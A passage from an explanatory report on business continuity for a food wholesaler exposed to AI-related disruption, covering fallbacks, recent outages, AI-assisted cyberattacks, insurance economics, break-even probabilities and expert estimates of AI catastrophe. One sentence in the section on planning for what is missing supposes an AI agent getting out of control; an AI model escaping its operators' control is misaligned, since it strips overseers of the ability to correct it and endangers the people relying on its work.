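| Delivering food | 24 hours for care homes, 3 days for restaurants | Drivers, diesel, addresses | Printed routes; agency drivers |
| Paying staff and suppliers | 7 days | Access to the bank | Repeat last month's payroll and correct it later |
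| Collecting money | 3 days | Signed delivery notes | Paper invoices |

The company could go only a short time without collecting money, because a 30-day attack would leave it with £6.3m and each day of uncollected sales ties up another £1m.

The figure of 17 people assumes that the average order is worth £500, so the wholesaler takes 2,000 orders a day, and that a clerk needs five minutes to take one by hand. Taking all 2,000 would need 167 hours of work, or 28 people spending six hours each on the telephone. The order desk normally takes 800 orders, which needs about 11 people. With 17 it can take 1,200, or 60% of normal sales, so the company has to train six people from other departments.

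In the stress test the company kept only 30% of its orders, partly because the order desk couldn't see what was in the cold stores. A stock list printed every night would fix that and bring the share to 40%. If staff also ring the customers who normally order through the software and recover a third of those orders, the share reaches 60%. The margin is then £120,000 a day, which still doesn't cover fixed costs of £150,000.

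| | Without the fallback | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders kept | 30% | 60% |
| Cash lost per day | £90,000 | £30,000 |
| Cost of a 30-day attack, with the £3m repair bill | £5.7m | £3.9m |
| Cost of a 60-day attack, with the £3m repair bill | £8.4m | £4.8m |
| How long £9m lasts | 100 days | 300 days |

The 60-day attack took the company below its £4.5m pass mark in the stress test. With the fallback, it would still have £7.2m.

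A continuity plan depends on the exercise that tests it. An IT department will naturally test whether it can restore a server, but a wholesaler needs to know whether it can take a care home's order by telephone and load it onto a lorry while the server is off. In October 2023 the Canadian government ran a simulated cyberattack on companies that operate critical infrastructure. The Logic reports that the exercise exposed a focus on digital defences at the expense of what happens in the real world when they fail. To test this, the wholesaler could switch off its ordering software on a quiet morning and count the orders that go out.

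### Planning for what is missing

Continuity planners can ignore most questions about causes because they usually prepare for the loss of staff, premises, systems or suppliers, and almost any disaster involves some combination of these. A flood, a criminal gang, a bankrupt vendor or a government order to switch off AI models could each take away the wholesaler's ordering software, and the same printed list and the same 17 people would help in each case. Planners don't have to estimate the chance that an AI agent will get out of control, or even believe that it could.

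The cause of a failure matters if it was an intruder, because restoring last night's copy of the data may also restore the intruder's access. The company should therefore keep older copies offline and have a specialist check them before it reconnects anything.

An AI model can also keep working but give wrong answers. *Rising to the AI resilience challenge* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, points out that AI failures often don't look like outages and may show up only as a slow decline in the quality of decisions. Staff may then not realise that they need to switch to a fallback. PwC sells help with this problem, but the gap is real, since most continuity plans start with an outage.

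The wholesaler can close some of the gap by having a person check a random sample of orders against customers' original messages. If the model misreads a share p of orders, the chance of catching at least one mistake in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software misreads 2% of orders, checking 50 orders gives a 64% chance of finding at least one error, and checking 150 gives a 95% chance. The plan should also specify who can turn the software off and how many errors justify doing so, because the operations manager may otherwise leave it running for a week in the hope that the next update fixes the problem.

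### Impact tolerances and exit plans

British financial regulators have made part of this process compulsory. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and payment firms have had to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest disruption that the firm or its regulator will accept. Firms can add other measures, such as the number of customers without access. They had until the end of March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

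Basing the limit on harm to other people is useful because a company that sets its recovery times only by its own losses will restore profitable services before those that vulnerable customers need. The rule also makes managers assume that the disruption has already happened, so they can't pass the test by arguing that it is unlikely.

A fallback keeps a service running temporarily, while an exit plan sets out how the organisation will leave a failed supplier permanently. Under DORA, the EU law behind the supplier registers, financial firms must have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move their data, and test the plans. Their contracts must also include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service. British regulators also ask banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed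 exit", in which the supplier has collapsed or stopped working and won't help with the move.

The fallback plan must last at least as long as the exit plan takes to carry out. If the wholesaler needs 30 days to install other ordering software, a telephone rota that exhausts its staff after ten days leaves a gap of 20 days.

An exit plan for AI software needs a few things that an ordinary one doesn't. The wholesaler should keep its own copy of customers' standing orders, prices and allergy notes in a plain file. It should also keep several hundred old orders with the correct results, so it can check within a day whether a replacement model reads them properly. These records would be just as useful if a developer withdrew the current model.

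Exit plans don't address most technology failures. The first annual report under the EU law found that outside suppliers caused about a third of them, according to Walker (2026) in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. Changing supplier wouldn't have helped with the others.

### Six failures since 2024

Recent outages give some idea of how long a fallback has to last:

| Failure | Immediate cause | How long |
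|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update to its security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, days to repair the computers |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | A fault in the automated system that keeps its internet addresses up to date | About 15 hours |
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | A mistaken configuration change | More than 8 hours |
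| Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, November 2025 | A file that grew too large for the company's software | About 6 hours, the first 3 the worst |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | No proven common cause | Up to 3 hours 37 minutes |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | A dormant Windows defect that maintenance and heavy traffic exposed | More than 24 hours |

CrowdStrike's failure was the most expensive. Crashed computers couldn't download the fix, so in most cases somebody had to go to each machine and delete a file. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of it.

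Airlines showed how much preparation can matter. American Airlines was close to normal within about a day. Delta cancelled roughly 7,000 flights over five days and put its loss at $500 million. Its computers came back sooner, but the software that matches crews to planes couldn't catch up with all the changes. The wholesaler would have a smaller backlog, because somebody has to type in every paper order afterwards, and the plan should allow for it. In England the failure took down the records system that many family doctors use, and surgeries went back to paper notes and handwritten prescriptions.

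The cloud failures of 2025 were shorter. According to *Your plan for the next system outage*, the Amazon failure took roughly 2,000 organisations offline, including Lloyds Banking Group, although the fault was in Virginia. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, put the insured cost at between $38 million and $581 million. When Microsoft's cloud failed nine days later, Alaska Airlines told passengers who couldn't check in online to get a boarding pass from staff. This was an easy fallback because airlines still have staff at airports. Cloudflare's failure made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people, so a company that had signed up with two AI developers as a precaution could have lost access to both because of a third firm it had no contract with.

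Using two developers would again not have been enough on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records. Claude and Grok began to fail within minutes of each other shortly after 9:25 a.m. in New York, and OpenAI reported trouble at 10:43. Ticong counted 93 minutes in which all three had problems, probably an upper figure because companies tend to close an incident some time after the worst is over. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages*, reported that services were returning by 11:49. Google never declared a Gemini outage, though some users had problems with it.

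OpenAI blamed a routing error, and Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", so other companies were using the same centre. An organisation exposed to the outage could hardly have known which companies these were.

AI outages of an hour or two are ordinary. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, which relies mainly on reports from users, counted 22 incidents in the year to that September, totalling about 22 and a half hours, or 0.26% of the year. The figure is for the consumer chatbot, and the service that software vendors buy may be more or less reliable. Either way, the wholesaler's customers could order again later that day.

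The Microsoft outage of 12 November 2026 lasted more than 24 hours and disrupted hospitals, courts and airlines in at least 74 countries, according to Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) says that maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from its Teams chat service had moved onto the email servers, and North American demand was at its peak. The system could normally have handled this combination, but this time it exposed a Windows defect.

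During a Microsoft outage, many customers found that they had no other way to talk to one another. *Microsoft outage disrupts structured notes trading* (2026) describes trades in complex investments going wrong because the documents were stuck in bankers' outboxes. Malakian (2026) reported in *‘It’s incredible that, in reality, there is no backup to this.’* that people in the industry wondered whether regulators would look harder at the big communications companies. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that more than 30 hours after Microsoft began investigating, it still hadn't said when it would fully fix the problem.

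All of these were accidents, and in each case a rich supplier worked urgently to fix the problem. These incidents are a good reason to plan for a day or two without any supplier, but they are little guide to how long a disaster would last if the supplier had been told to stay offline or an attacker still had access.

### When the attacker has AI

Attacks last longer than accidents. In spring 2025 criminals broke into the computer systems of the Co-op, a British food retailer. The company disconnected its systems while the attack was still under way, which probably spared it the much longer shutdown that Marks & Spencer suffered. It still ran short of stock and lost about £206m in sales. During the shortage it sent extra stock to its most remote shops, where islanders had no other supermarket. A wholesaler should plan in advance to give the care homes it supplies similar priority.

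KNP, a haulage group in Northamptonshire, collapsed after criminals locked its systems in June 2023, even though it had cyber insurance. About 700 people lost their jobs. The administrators said the attack had affected its financial information and, eventually, its ability to raise money. KNP already had money troubles, so the attack wasn't the only cause. But a lender that can't see a company's accounts may not lend, so organisations have good reason to keep a recent copy of their accounts offline.

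Those attacks did not require frontier AI. Since April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people have been able to find software flaws faster. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, noted that firms may have less time to deal with each flaw as a result.

Every fix also tells attackers something. Once a software company publishes one, an attacker can compare the old and new versions, see what changed, and attack anybody who hasn't installed it. AI makes that comparison quicker. The number of known flaws that a company has open at any moment is roughly

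open flaws = new fixes per day × days taken to install each one

If the wholesaler's suppliers publish one fix a day and it installs each after 14 days, it has 14 unfixed flaws at a time. Fourteen days is the limit that Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic security scheme, sets for fixing serious flaws. At five fixes a day, the same delay leaves 70 flaws unfixed, and the company would have to install each fix within about three days to get back to 14.

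Installing fixes quickly is also risky, because a faulty one can crash computers, as CrowdStrike's update did in 2024. A sensible compromise is to install fixes on a few computers first, wait a few hours, and then do the rest, starting with those exposed to the internet. This wouldn't have helped many companies then, because CrowdStrike sent that type of update to everyone at once. It has since given customers more control over the timing. The wholesaler could ask its other suppliers whether they do the same.

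The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury suggest in a joint statement that firms consider AI-enabled defences that can work at the speed of AI-driven attacks. A bank can build these itself, but a wholesaler will mostly get them in products it already buys, so it should check that they are switched on.

In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber agency, reported a marked rise since September in attacks that combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the agency's view that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. For an ordinary company, this means installing security updates, requiring a second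 proof of identity at login, limiting who can access which systems, and keeping offline backups.

The finding covers only attacks that somebody noticed, so it may miss the cleverest ones. Even if good practice stops nearly all attacks, more will get through when attackers try more often. If it stops 98 of every 100 attempts, an increase from 100 attempts to 500 raises the number that succeed from two to ten. The company therefore needs the printed stock list as well as the fixes.

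### Rehearsing and recovering together

Financial firms rehearse failures together, and exposed organisations in other sectors can use some of the results. In October 2026 the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, made up of British financial firms and authorities, simulated the disruption of a global cloud company, Business Quarter reports. In December the financial authorities will practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once. The exercise isn't for firms, but they would benefit if officials learned in advance who makes which decision.

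The Bank of England runs a forum where systemically important banks and the companies behind payment and settlement systems share what they learn from using frontier AI for cyber defence. The forum began in July and publishes its main findings, according to the Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026). One article in the Bank's *Frontier AI* series covers how to build a harness, the software around a model that controls what the model can do. It is written for specialists, so the wholesaler's software vendor is more likely to read it than the wholesaler is. Breeden told Parliament that the resilience group has also published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies. Anyone can use these for a tabletop exercise.

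The G7's cyber experts ran a joint exercise on 18 May 2026, and the Bank of Canada (2026) says the group now plans to hold such exercises more often. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that finance ministers approved drills on frontier AI in October.

American exercises offer a better model for catastrophe because they combine disasters. In November 2025, SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade body, ran a drill in which nearly 1,000 participants responded to a simulated Category 5 hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a market infrastructure failure and a state-backed cyberattack, all at once. SIFMA (2026) reports that the overlap stretched everyone's resources thin. Its review found that the sector was confident in its resilience, but that some members could understand systemic risks better. Outside finance, the American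 cyber agency CISA brought together more than 2,200 people from government and critical industries to practise for an attack through badly configured cloud services (*Cyber Storm IX After Action Report*, 2024). A food wholesalers' association could run something similar for its members in a morning.

During a disaster, mutual aid is more useful than having held a joint exercise. American electricity companies have lent one another repair crews for decades, and after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 tens of thousands of workers came from other utilities. Canada's telephone companies signed a mutual aid agreement in 2022, under government pressure, after a failure at Rogers cut off millions of customers for most of a day.

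The wholesaler could agree with several others that each will set aside 10% of its capacity for a partner in trouble. It can keep 60% of its orders by taking them by telephone, so four partners could cover the other 40%. The partners should be far enough away to escape the same flood but within driving distance. They should also use different ordering software on a different cloud, so that an attack on one vendor's customers doesn't disable them all. Because the partners are competitors, a lawyer should limit the agreement to emergency supply and keep prices out of it. In March 2020 the British government had to relax competition law so that supermarkets could cooperate.

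Under a scheme called Sheltered Harbor, American banks save customers' account data every night in a common format and keep it in an isolated vault. If a bank's systems are beyond repair, another institution can read the data and give customers basic access to their accounts. Wholesalers could do the same with standing orders, delivery addresses and dietary notes. Because the notes are sensitive, each wholesaler should encrypt its own file and keep the key on paper in a safe.

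Mengesha proposes a registry of plans for AI emergencies. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and for plans that depend on the same thing. A company might also have to post a bond, which it would lose if it didn't act as promised. Nobody has built the registry, and Mengesha expects companies to resist because publishing a plan would leave them less free to change it. A wholesaler probably wouldn't be asked to file, but it would benefit if its cloud company had to disclose what it would shut off first.

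### Where continuity plans break

Many plans cover only a few days because most incidents are that short. Six people from accounts can take orders for a week, but if they do it for five weeks, the invoices won't be sent. A plan for 60 days needs a rota, temporary staff and a list of work the company will stop doing. A simple test is to ask each department what would go wrong on day 30.

Some fallbacks depend on the thing that failed. Microsoft's list of services hit in November included email, as well as SharePoint and OneDrive, where companies keep documents, perhaps including their continuity plans. Part of the wholesaler's 40% arrives by email, so that channel could fail on the same day as the AI software. The telephone is also less independent than it looks, because Britain is due to retire its old telephone network at the end of January 2027, and calls will then go over the internet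 and need power at both ends. A few mobile phones on two different networks and a paper copy of the plan cost very little.

Rogers had the same trouble in 2022. Its engineers lost the internal network they needed to find the fault, which delayed diagnosis by hours. Competitors offered to carry its customers, but Rogers couldn't reach the systems it needed to move them.

A fallback can also use up a supply that others need. In June 2024 criminals locked the systems of Synnovis, which tests blood for several large London hospitals. Doctors couldn't match blood quickly, so they gave more patients type O, which is safe for almost everyone. This worked for the patients but ran down the national stock, and the NHS had to appeal for donors. For the wholesaler, agency drivers and hired generators could run short in the same way.

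Automation also erodes the skills that a manual fallback needs. When ransomware struck the aluminium maker Norsk Hydro in 2019, some plants kept running by hand, and retired workers who remembered the old methods came back to help. The attack still cost the company roughly $70 million. A company that closed its order desk years ago would have to rely on its retired clerks being available.

Evidence from AI use also supports this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. When experienced doctors worked without it, they found growths in 28% of patients before the introduction and 22% afterwards. Other changes over those months, such as in the doctors' workload, may explain part of the drop. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the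 Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) suggests that some skills last longer than others. In a simulator, airline pilots who seldom flew by hand could still control the plane well, but they had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. By analogy, the wholesaler's staff will probably still be able to write down an order, but may no longer know which substitute is safe for a resident with a nut allergy. One way to keep that knowledge is to have everybody on the rota spend half a day a month at the order desk.

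Finally, the staff may be victims too. In a pandemic the drivers are ill or looking after children, and if payments fail, they may not be able to buy petrol to get to work. In July 2021, when Britain's contact-tracing app told hundreds of thousands of people to stay at home, the government let about 10,000 workers at large food depots and factories take daily tests instead. A regional wholesaler couldn't count on being included. Its plan should record who lives within walking distance, who has young children and who can drive a lorry, and should allow for perhaps half the staff being away. If 9 of the 17 people on the telephones don't come in, the other 8 can take 576 orders a day, or 29% of normal, and the company again loses about £92,000 a day.

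### What continuity takes for granted

Business continuity planning does not require knowing how often a disruption will happen or exactly how large the loss will be, because it starts from how long customers can wait. It can also work without warning if the lists are already printed, though somebody still has to notice when a model fails without obvious signs. It assumes that the organisation survives and has enough cash to pay staff through weeks of losses.

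Business continuity depends less on outside help than insurance does. An organisation that relies on a second AI vendor, a partner's lorries or outside specialists needs them to be unharmed, but one with its own paper, people and generator can keep a basic service going without them. It therefore makes sense to build at least one fallback entirely in-house, even a poor one, before paying for a better one from somebody else.

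Continuity plans assume that an organisation can get help from somewhere unaffected, and this is the hardest assumption to meet. When a loss is confined to one organisation, there is nearly always a telephone, a rival supplier or a neighbour to turn to. In a sector-wide loss, many of the neighbours are in trouble too, so the organisation has to rely more on its in-house fallbacks. In a societal-scale loss, the wholesaler's normal recovery times would no longer apply, but it could still make use of the food already in its cold stores and the printed addresses of its care homes. The local council, which has a legal duty to plan for emergencies, should know in advance that the company has both, and should have the mobile number of somebody who can open the gates.

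## How much to spend, and on which measures

The wholesaler could spend money on a telephone rota, a second AI provider, more cyber insurance or a campaign for safer AI, or it could hold more cash. It can't afford to do all of these. Nobody can tell it how likely an AI catastrophe is, but most of these choices depend less on that probability than they seem to.

### Insurance, loss reduction and probability reduction

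In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker distinguished three ways to spend money against a possible loss. Insurance pays someone else to bear part of the loss. Loss reduction, which they called self-insurance, makes the loss smaller if it happens. Probability reduction, which they called self-protection, makes it less likely. Courbage, Rey and Treich give examples in *Prevention and precaution*: sprinklers reduce the damage from a fire, stronger locks make a burglary less likely, and good brakes make a car accident both less likely and less severe.

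Each has its own condition for being worth another pound. Let p be the yearly chance of the loss, and m the value of a pound just after the loss compared with a pound in a normal year. For most companies m is above 1, because one that is short of cash may miss its payroll or lose its credit line. When p is small, the conditions are roughly:

- Insurance: p × m > the price of £1 of cover
- Loss reduction: p × m × the loss avoided per extra £1 > 1
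- Probability reduction: the fall in p per extra £1 × m × the loss > 1

If the chance of a loss is 2% and each pound of cover costs 3p, insurance loses the buyer money on average. It is still worth buying if a pound after the loss is worth more to the buyer than £1.50 in normal times.

With m at 1, spending £10,000 a year on probability reduction pays for itself if it cuts the yearly chance of the £5.7m attack by about 0.18 percentage points. Better login security might do that for the wholesaler's own systems, but the wholesaler can't spend £10,000 in a way that reduces the chance of someone else's model going wrong by that much. An exposed organisation can only insure against the AI hazard itself or reduce the losses it would cause.

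Being able to reduce only the damage from an attack, and not its likelihood, is less of a handicap than it sounds. If the yearly chance of the attack is 10%, the telephone fallback, which cuts the cost of an attack from £5.7m to £3.9m, reduces the average yearly loss from £570,000 to £390,000. A security measure that cut the chance to 6.8% would give about the same average, but the company would still lose £5.7m in the year it was attacked. Courbage and colleagues report that, in the standard model, more cautious people always spend more on reducing the size of a loss, but don't always spend more on reducing its probability. This is because, when prevention fails, they bear the full loss on top of what they spent trying to prevent it.

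### When insurance is missing

Ehrlich and Becker showed that insurance and loss reduction are substitutes. If insurance becomes dearer, a sensible buyer takes less of it and spends more on making the loss smaller. The wholesaler's cyber policy, with its £0.5m deductible and £5m limit, shows why. If the fallback costs £150,000 a year, the yearly chance of an attack at which it pays for itself depends heavily on whether the insurer pays:

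| Event | Company's loss without the fallback | With it | Chance needed for the fallback to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day attack, insurer pays | £0.7m | £0.5m | 75% |
| 60-day attack, insurer pays | £3.4m | £0.5m | 5% |
| 30-day attack, an exclusion applies | £5.7m | £3.9m | 8% |

If a board fully trusted its insurer and expected no attack to last longer than a month, it would see the fallback as a waste of money. In that case, most of the benefit would go to the insurer, which would pay out £1.6m less, so the company should ask for a lower premium. Once the insurer excludes AI-related attacks, the fallback is worth having at a much lower probability of attack. The company should redo this calculation at every renewal and move money from premiums to fallbacks when cover shrinks.

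People don't balance insurance against loss reduction very precisely. In a laboratory experiment, *Behavioral foundations of the substitutability between insurance and self-insurance*, participants shifted towards loss reduction when the unit price of insurance rose, but they kept their total protection fairly stable and didn't find the best mix.

Going without insurance can also be rational. Ehrlich and Yin (2012) point out in *The Problem of the Uninsured* that only 17% of California's homeowners had earthquake insurance, and argue that even cautious people may reject cover that is too expensive for the risk they face.

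*Substitution between insurance and self-insurance* finds that the substitution result still holds when the policyholder has only an ambiguous idea of the risk. But the result can fail when loss reduction is unreliable. The worst outcome is then a loss plus a fallback that doesn't work, so a company without insurance may sensibly spend less on the fallback. The remedy is to test the fallback before relying on it.

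Loss reduction and insurance can also fail to be substitutes when losses come in many sizes. *Self-insurance and market insurance substitutability* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2026) shows that the two can be complements when loss reduction barely affects the chances of very large losses and insurance is expensive relative to average claims. The telephone rota is loss reduction of this kind, because it works well for a month without software but does little if payments fail across the whole country. The wholesaler would want both the rota and a policy for losses of that size, but no insurer offers one.

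### What experts think the chances are

Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near zero to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates including 46% from Paul Christiano, above 95% from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9% from Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that others put the chance near zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%.

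Surveys are better evidence than lists of famous people, but their results differ too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by AI experts and by superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts.

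| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Kauk, 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment, no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; the middle 90% of answers run from 0% to 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if it is rapid |
| The same experts | The same, by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |
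| The same experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | 62% (superforecasters 70%) |
| MIT, 272 experts | A catastrophe from any one of 18 kinds of AI risk, by 2030 | At least 10% for each kind |

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. A disaster that killed two million people would count as a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts, but the threshold in the forecasters' question is about 400 times as many deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that many experts give no time limit for their estimates, so a 20% chance in the next decade can look the same as a 20% chance ever.

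The rest of the disagreement is real, and track records don't settle it. The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a tournament in 2022 in which superforecasters thought an AI disaster much less likely than specialists did. In 2025, its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the forecasts on 38 short-term questions. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI progress. That error is a reason to raise the lower estimates somewhat, but it doesn't show how dangerous the progress is.

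A finance director could ask an AI model instead, but the answer probably wouldn't be independent evidence. Kauk put the question about extinction or disempowerment to 241 models and got a median of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their answers vary far less than the researchers' do, probably because the models learned from the same published surveys.

Carpenter and colleagues explain why better surveys won't solve this problem. When regulators assess a new drug, they know what liver damage looks like and need only estimate how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the harmful events, so some of the probabilities have no defined event to refer to.

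### The break-even probability

The wholesaler can avoid most of this argument by turning the question round. Instead of estimating the chance of a disaster and working out what to spend, it takes the cost of a measure and works out how likely a disaster would have to be for the measure to pay:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ money saved per event

The telephone fallback costs £0.15m a year for training, drills and extra staff hours, and saves £1.8m in a 30-day attack. Its break-even probability is 0.15 ÷ 1.8, or about 8% a year, which is one such attack every 12 years. If a pound after an attack is worth £1.50 in normal money, the break-even probability falls to just under 6%.

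The board then only has to decide whether such an event, from any cause, is more or less likely than that. A director who thinks AI is mostly hype and one who expects a disaster by 2030 can both vote for the rota, if the sceptic is worried enough about ordinary criminals.

Eight per cent is still a high bar for a single kind of event. The experts' 62% comes with an even chance that the harmful event, if it happens, happens by 2035. That works out at about 4% a year for an event somewhere in the world, and most such events would miss the wholesaler. The fallback has to earn its cost from several causes together:

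| Event | Money saved | Board's guess at yearly chance | Average saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day attack | £1.8m | 3% | £54,000 |
| 60-day attack | £3.6m | 1% | £36,000 |
| AI provider unavailable for 30 days | £1.2m | 2% | £24,000 |
| Three-day fault at the software vendor | £0.12m | 33% | £40,000 |

The average saving totals £154,000, just above the cost, and none of it depends on an AI catastrophe. If better AI models double the chance of both attacks, the saving rises to £244,000.

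Measures that help against many causes come out well in this calculation, while specialised ones need to be cheap. Suppose a second AI provider would save the wholesaler £1.8m if one developer withdrew its model for 30 days. At £150,000 a year, it has the same break-even probability as the telephone rota, but only one of the four events counts towards that probability. At the board's 2% probability for that event, it saves an average of £36,000 a year, so it is worth buying at £30,000 but not at £150,000. The saving would be smaller if the wholesaler already had the rota, because the two measures prevent some of the same losses.

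The board's guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and its estimate in pounds doesn't include the care homes. If the rota is the only way to get food to them within a day, the company should pay for it even if the total comes to £100,000.

#### Why unsurvivable outcomes drop out

The rota saves nothing if AI destroys the company or the society around it, so the chance of that adds nothing to the average saving. The calculation for next year's rota is the same whether a director puts the risk of human extinction at 1% or 50%. The 10% that Kauk got from AI models should therefore never be used as p in the formula, even if it came with a date.

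High extinction risk makes a small difference to purchases that take years to pay off. If there were a 2% chance of extinction each year, a generator built to last ten years would give about nine years of service on average, which is a slight argument for renting one instead.

### Cash, bonds and AI shares

Cash doesn't reduce a loss, but it helps a company survive while the loss continues. With the telephone fallback, the £9m left after the repair bill lasts 300 days instead of 100. Without the fallback, the wholesaler would need £27m to last 300 days. If holding cash costs the company 4% a year more than the cash earns, the extra £18m would cost £720,000 a year, nearly five times as much as the fallback.

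Cash helps with nearly any disruption, including closed restaurants, which a telephone rota can't reopen. It makes sense to fund the cheap fallbacks first and then hold cash for what they don't cover. The wholesaler should also turn some of its undrawn credit into cash. At the same 4%, borrowing £3m for a fixed term and leaving it on deposit costs £120,000 a year, and the bank can't cancel the loan at short notice.

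Long-term government bonds could be a very bad place for a large reserve if AI succeeds spectacularly, though they gain value in the Norwegian fund's AI correction because interest rates fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy that grows 30% a year after AI transforms it. Interest rates settle at about 35%, because people who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to lend at low rates today. At that rate, a ten-year bond that pays 4% a year and cost £100 would be worth about £16, while a one-year bond would be worth £77.

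The model assumes growth of 30% a year, but bond yields don't seem to reflect such a simple forecast. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, notes earlier evidence that American bond yields fell around the release of mostly proprietary AI models. Björkegren added models that anyone can download and found that long-term yields moved in opposite directions after the two kinds of release. The wholesaler doesn't need to predict which way yields will move, because a reserve it may need next month belongs in deposits or bonds that mature within a year. But a pension scheme's promises stretch over decades, and their present cost falls when interest rates rise, so long bonds can match them.

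#### Holding AI shares against being displaced by AI

People who might lose income to AI could buy shares in AI companies, which should rise in value if that happens. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models this idea, defining a "singularity" as a sudden jump in AI productivity that reduces the typical investor's income. In its main example, total output rises by 50% but ordinary households' share of it halves, leaving them with 75% of what they had (1.5 × 0.5). AI companies' share of all dividends grows from 15% to 32%, so their dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs.

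The hedge is partial for two reasons. Much of the gain goes to founders, early investors and companies that don't exist yet, and ordinary investors can't buy those stakes. Anthropic's planned share sale will let them buy into one such company, but not into future ones. The protection is also expensive because other investors want it. In the model, if the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per pound of dividends as other shares. The premium shrinks as the chance of extinction rises, because no shares pay out after extinction.

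Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote only the preface, and AI agents generated the rest. Chen warns there that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, but the hedging result doesn't depend on it.

AI shares are a poor choice for the wholesaler, because a food company has more to fear from an AI bust. If it put £2m of its reserve into them and their price kept pace with dividends in Chen's example, it would have £6.4m after a singularity. In a bust, with a fall like the 53% in the Norwegian test, it would have £0.94m just as its customers started paying late. The hedge suits an organisation whose income falls when AI succeeds and that can wait out a crash, such as the pension fund of a translators' association, though even that fund may already own enough AI shares.

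| Asset | AI bust | AI takes customers' jobs | Attack or closure lasting weeks | Payments and power fail nationally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposits | Keep their value | Keep their value, and interest may rise | Pay wages and repairs | Little use until banks reopen |
| Long-term bonds | Probably gain | Could lose most of their value | Can be sold | Little use |
| AI shares | Lose heavily | Probably gain | May have to be sold at a bad time | Little use |
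| Diesel, food, spare parts | Little use | Little use | Useful | Very useful |

#### When money is of little use

In August 2026 the head of Norway's fund said that nuclear war or biological terrorism would make a financial fund worthless to the country (Tangen 2026, *The Finance Speech*). Norway had set up an earlier fund, the State Reserve Fund, in 1904 for national disasters, and invested it in British, French and German government bonds, then about the safest assets anyone could buy. The fund lost much of its value after the First World War began, and the government wound it up in 1925.

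A reserve of goods is a better precaution against such disasters. Keeping a few weeks of diesel in reserve costs a wholesaler little, because it will use the diesel anyway and only has to buy it earlier.

### Does preparing weaken prevention?

The main objection to this spending is that it may make disasters more likely, because companies and governments that can cope better with AI accidents may do less to prevent them. Ehrlich and Yin show that, for a given amount of insurance, reducing the size of a loss and reducing its probability are substitutes, so someone who gets better at one should spend less on the other. Britain's flu planners made a similar choice when they prepared to cope with a pandemic instead of containing it.

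The result concerns a single decision-maker who pays for both and bears the loss. A government fits that description quite well, so the objection is serious there. A ministry with a fixed budget for AI risk could spend it all on emergency exercises and neglect the inspection of developers. A food wholesaler hardly fits the description, because its £150,000 would never have gone to a safety laboratory.

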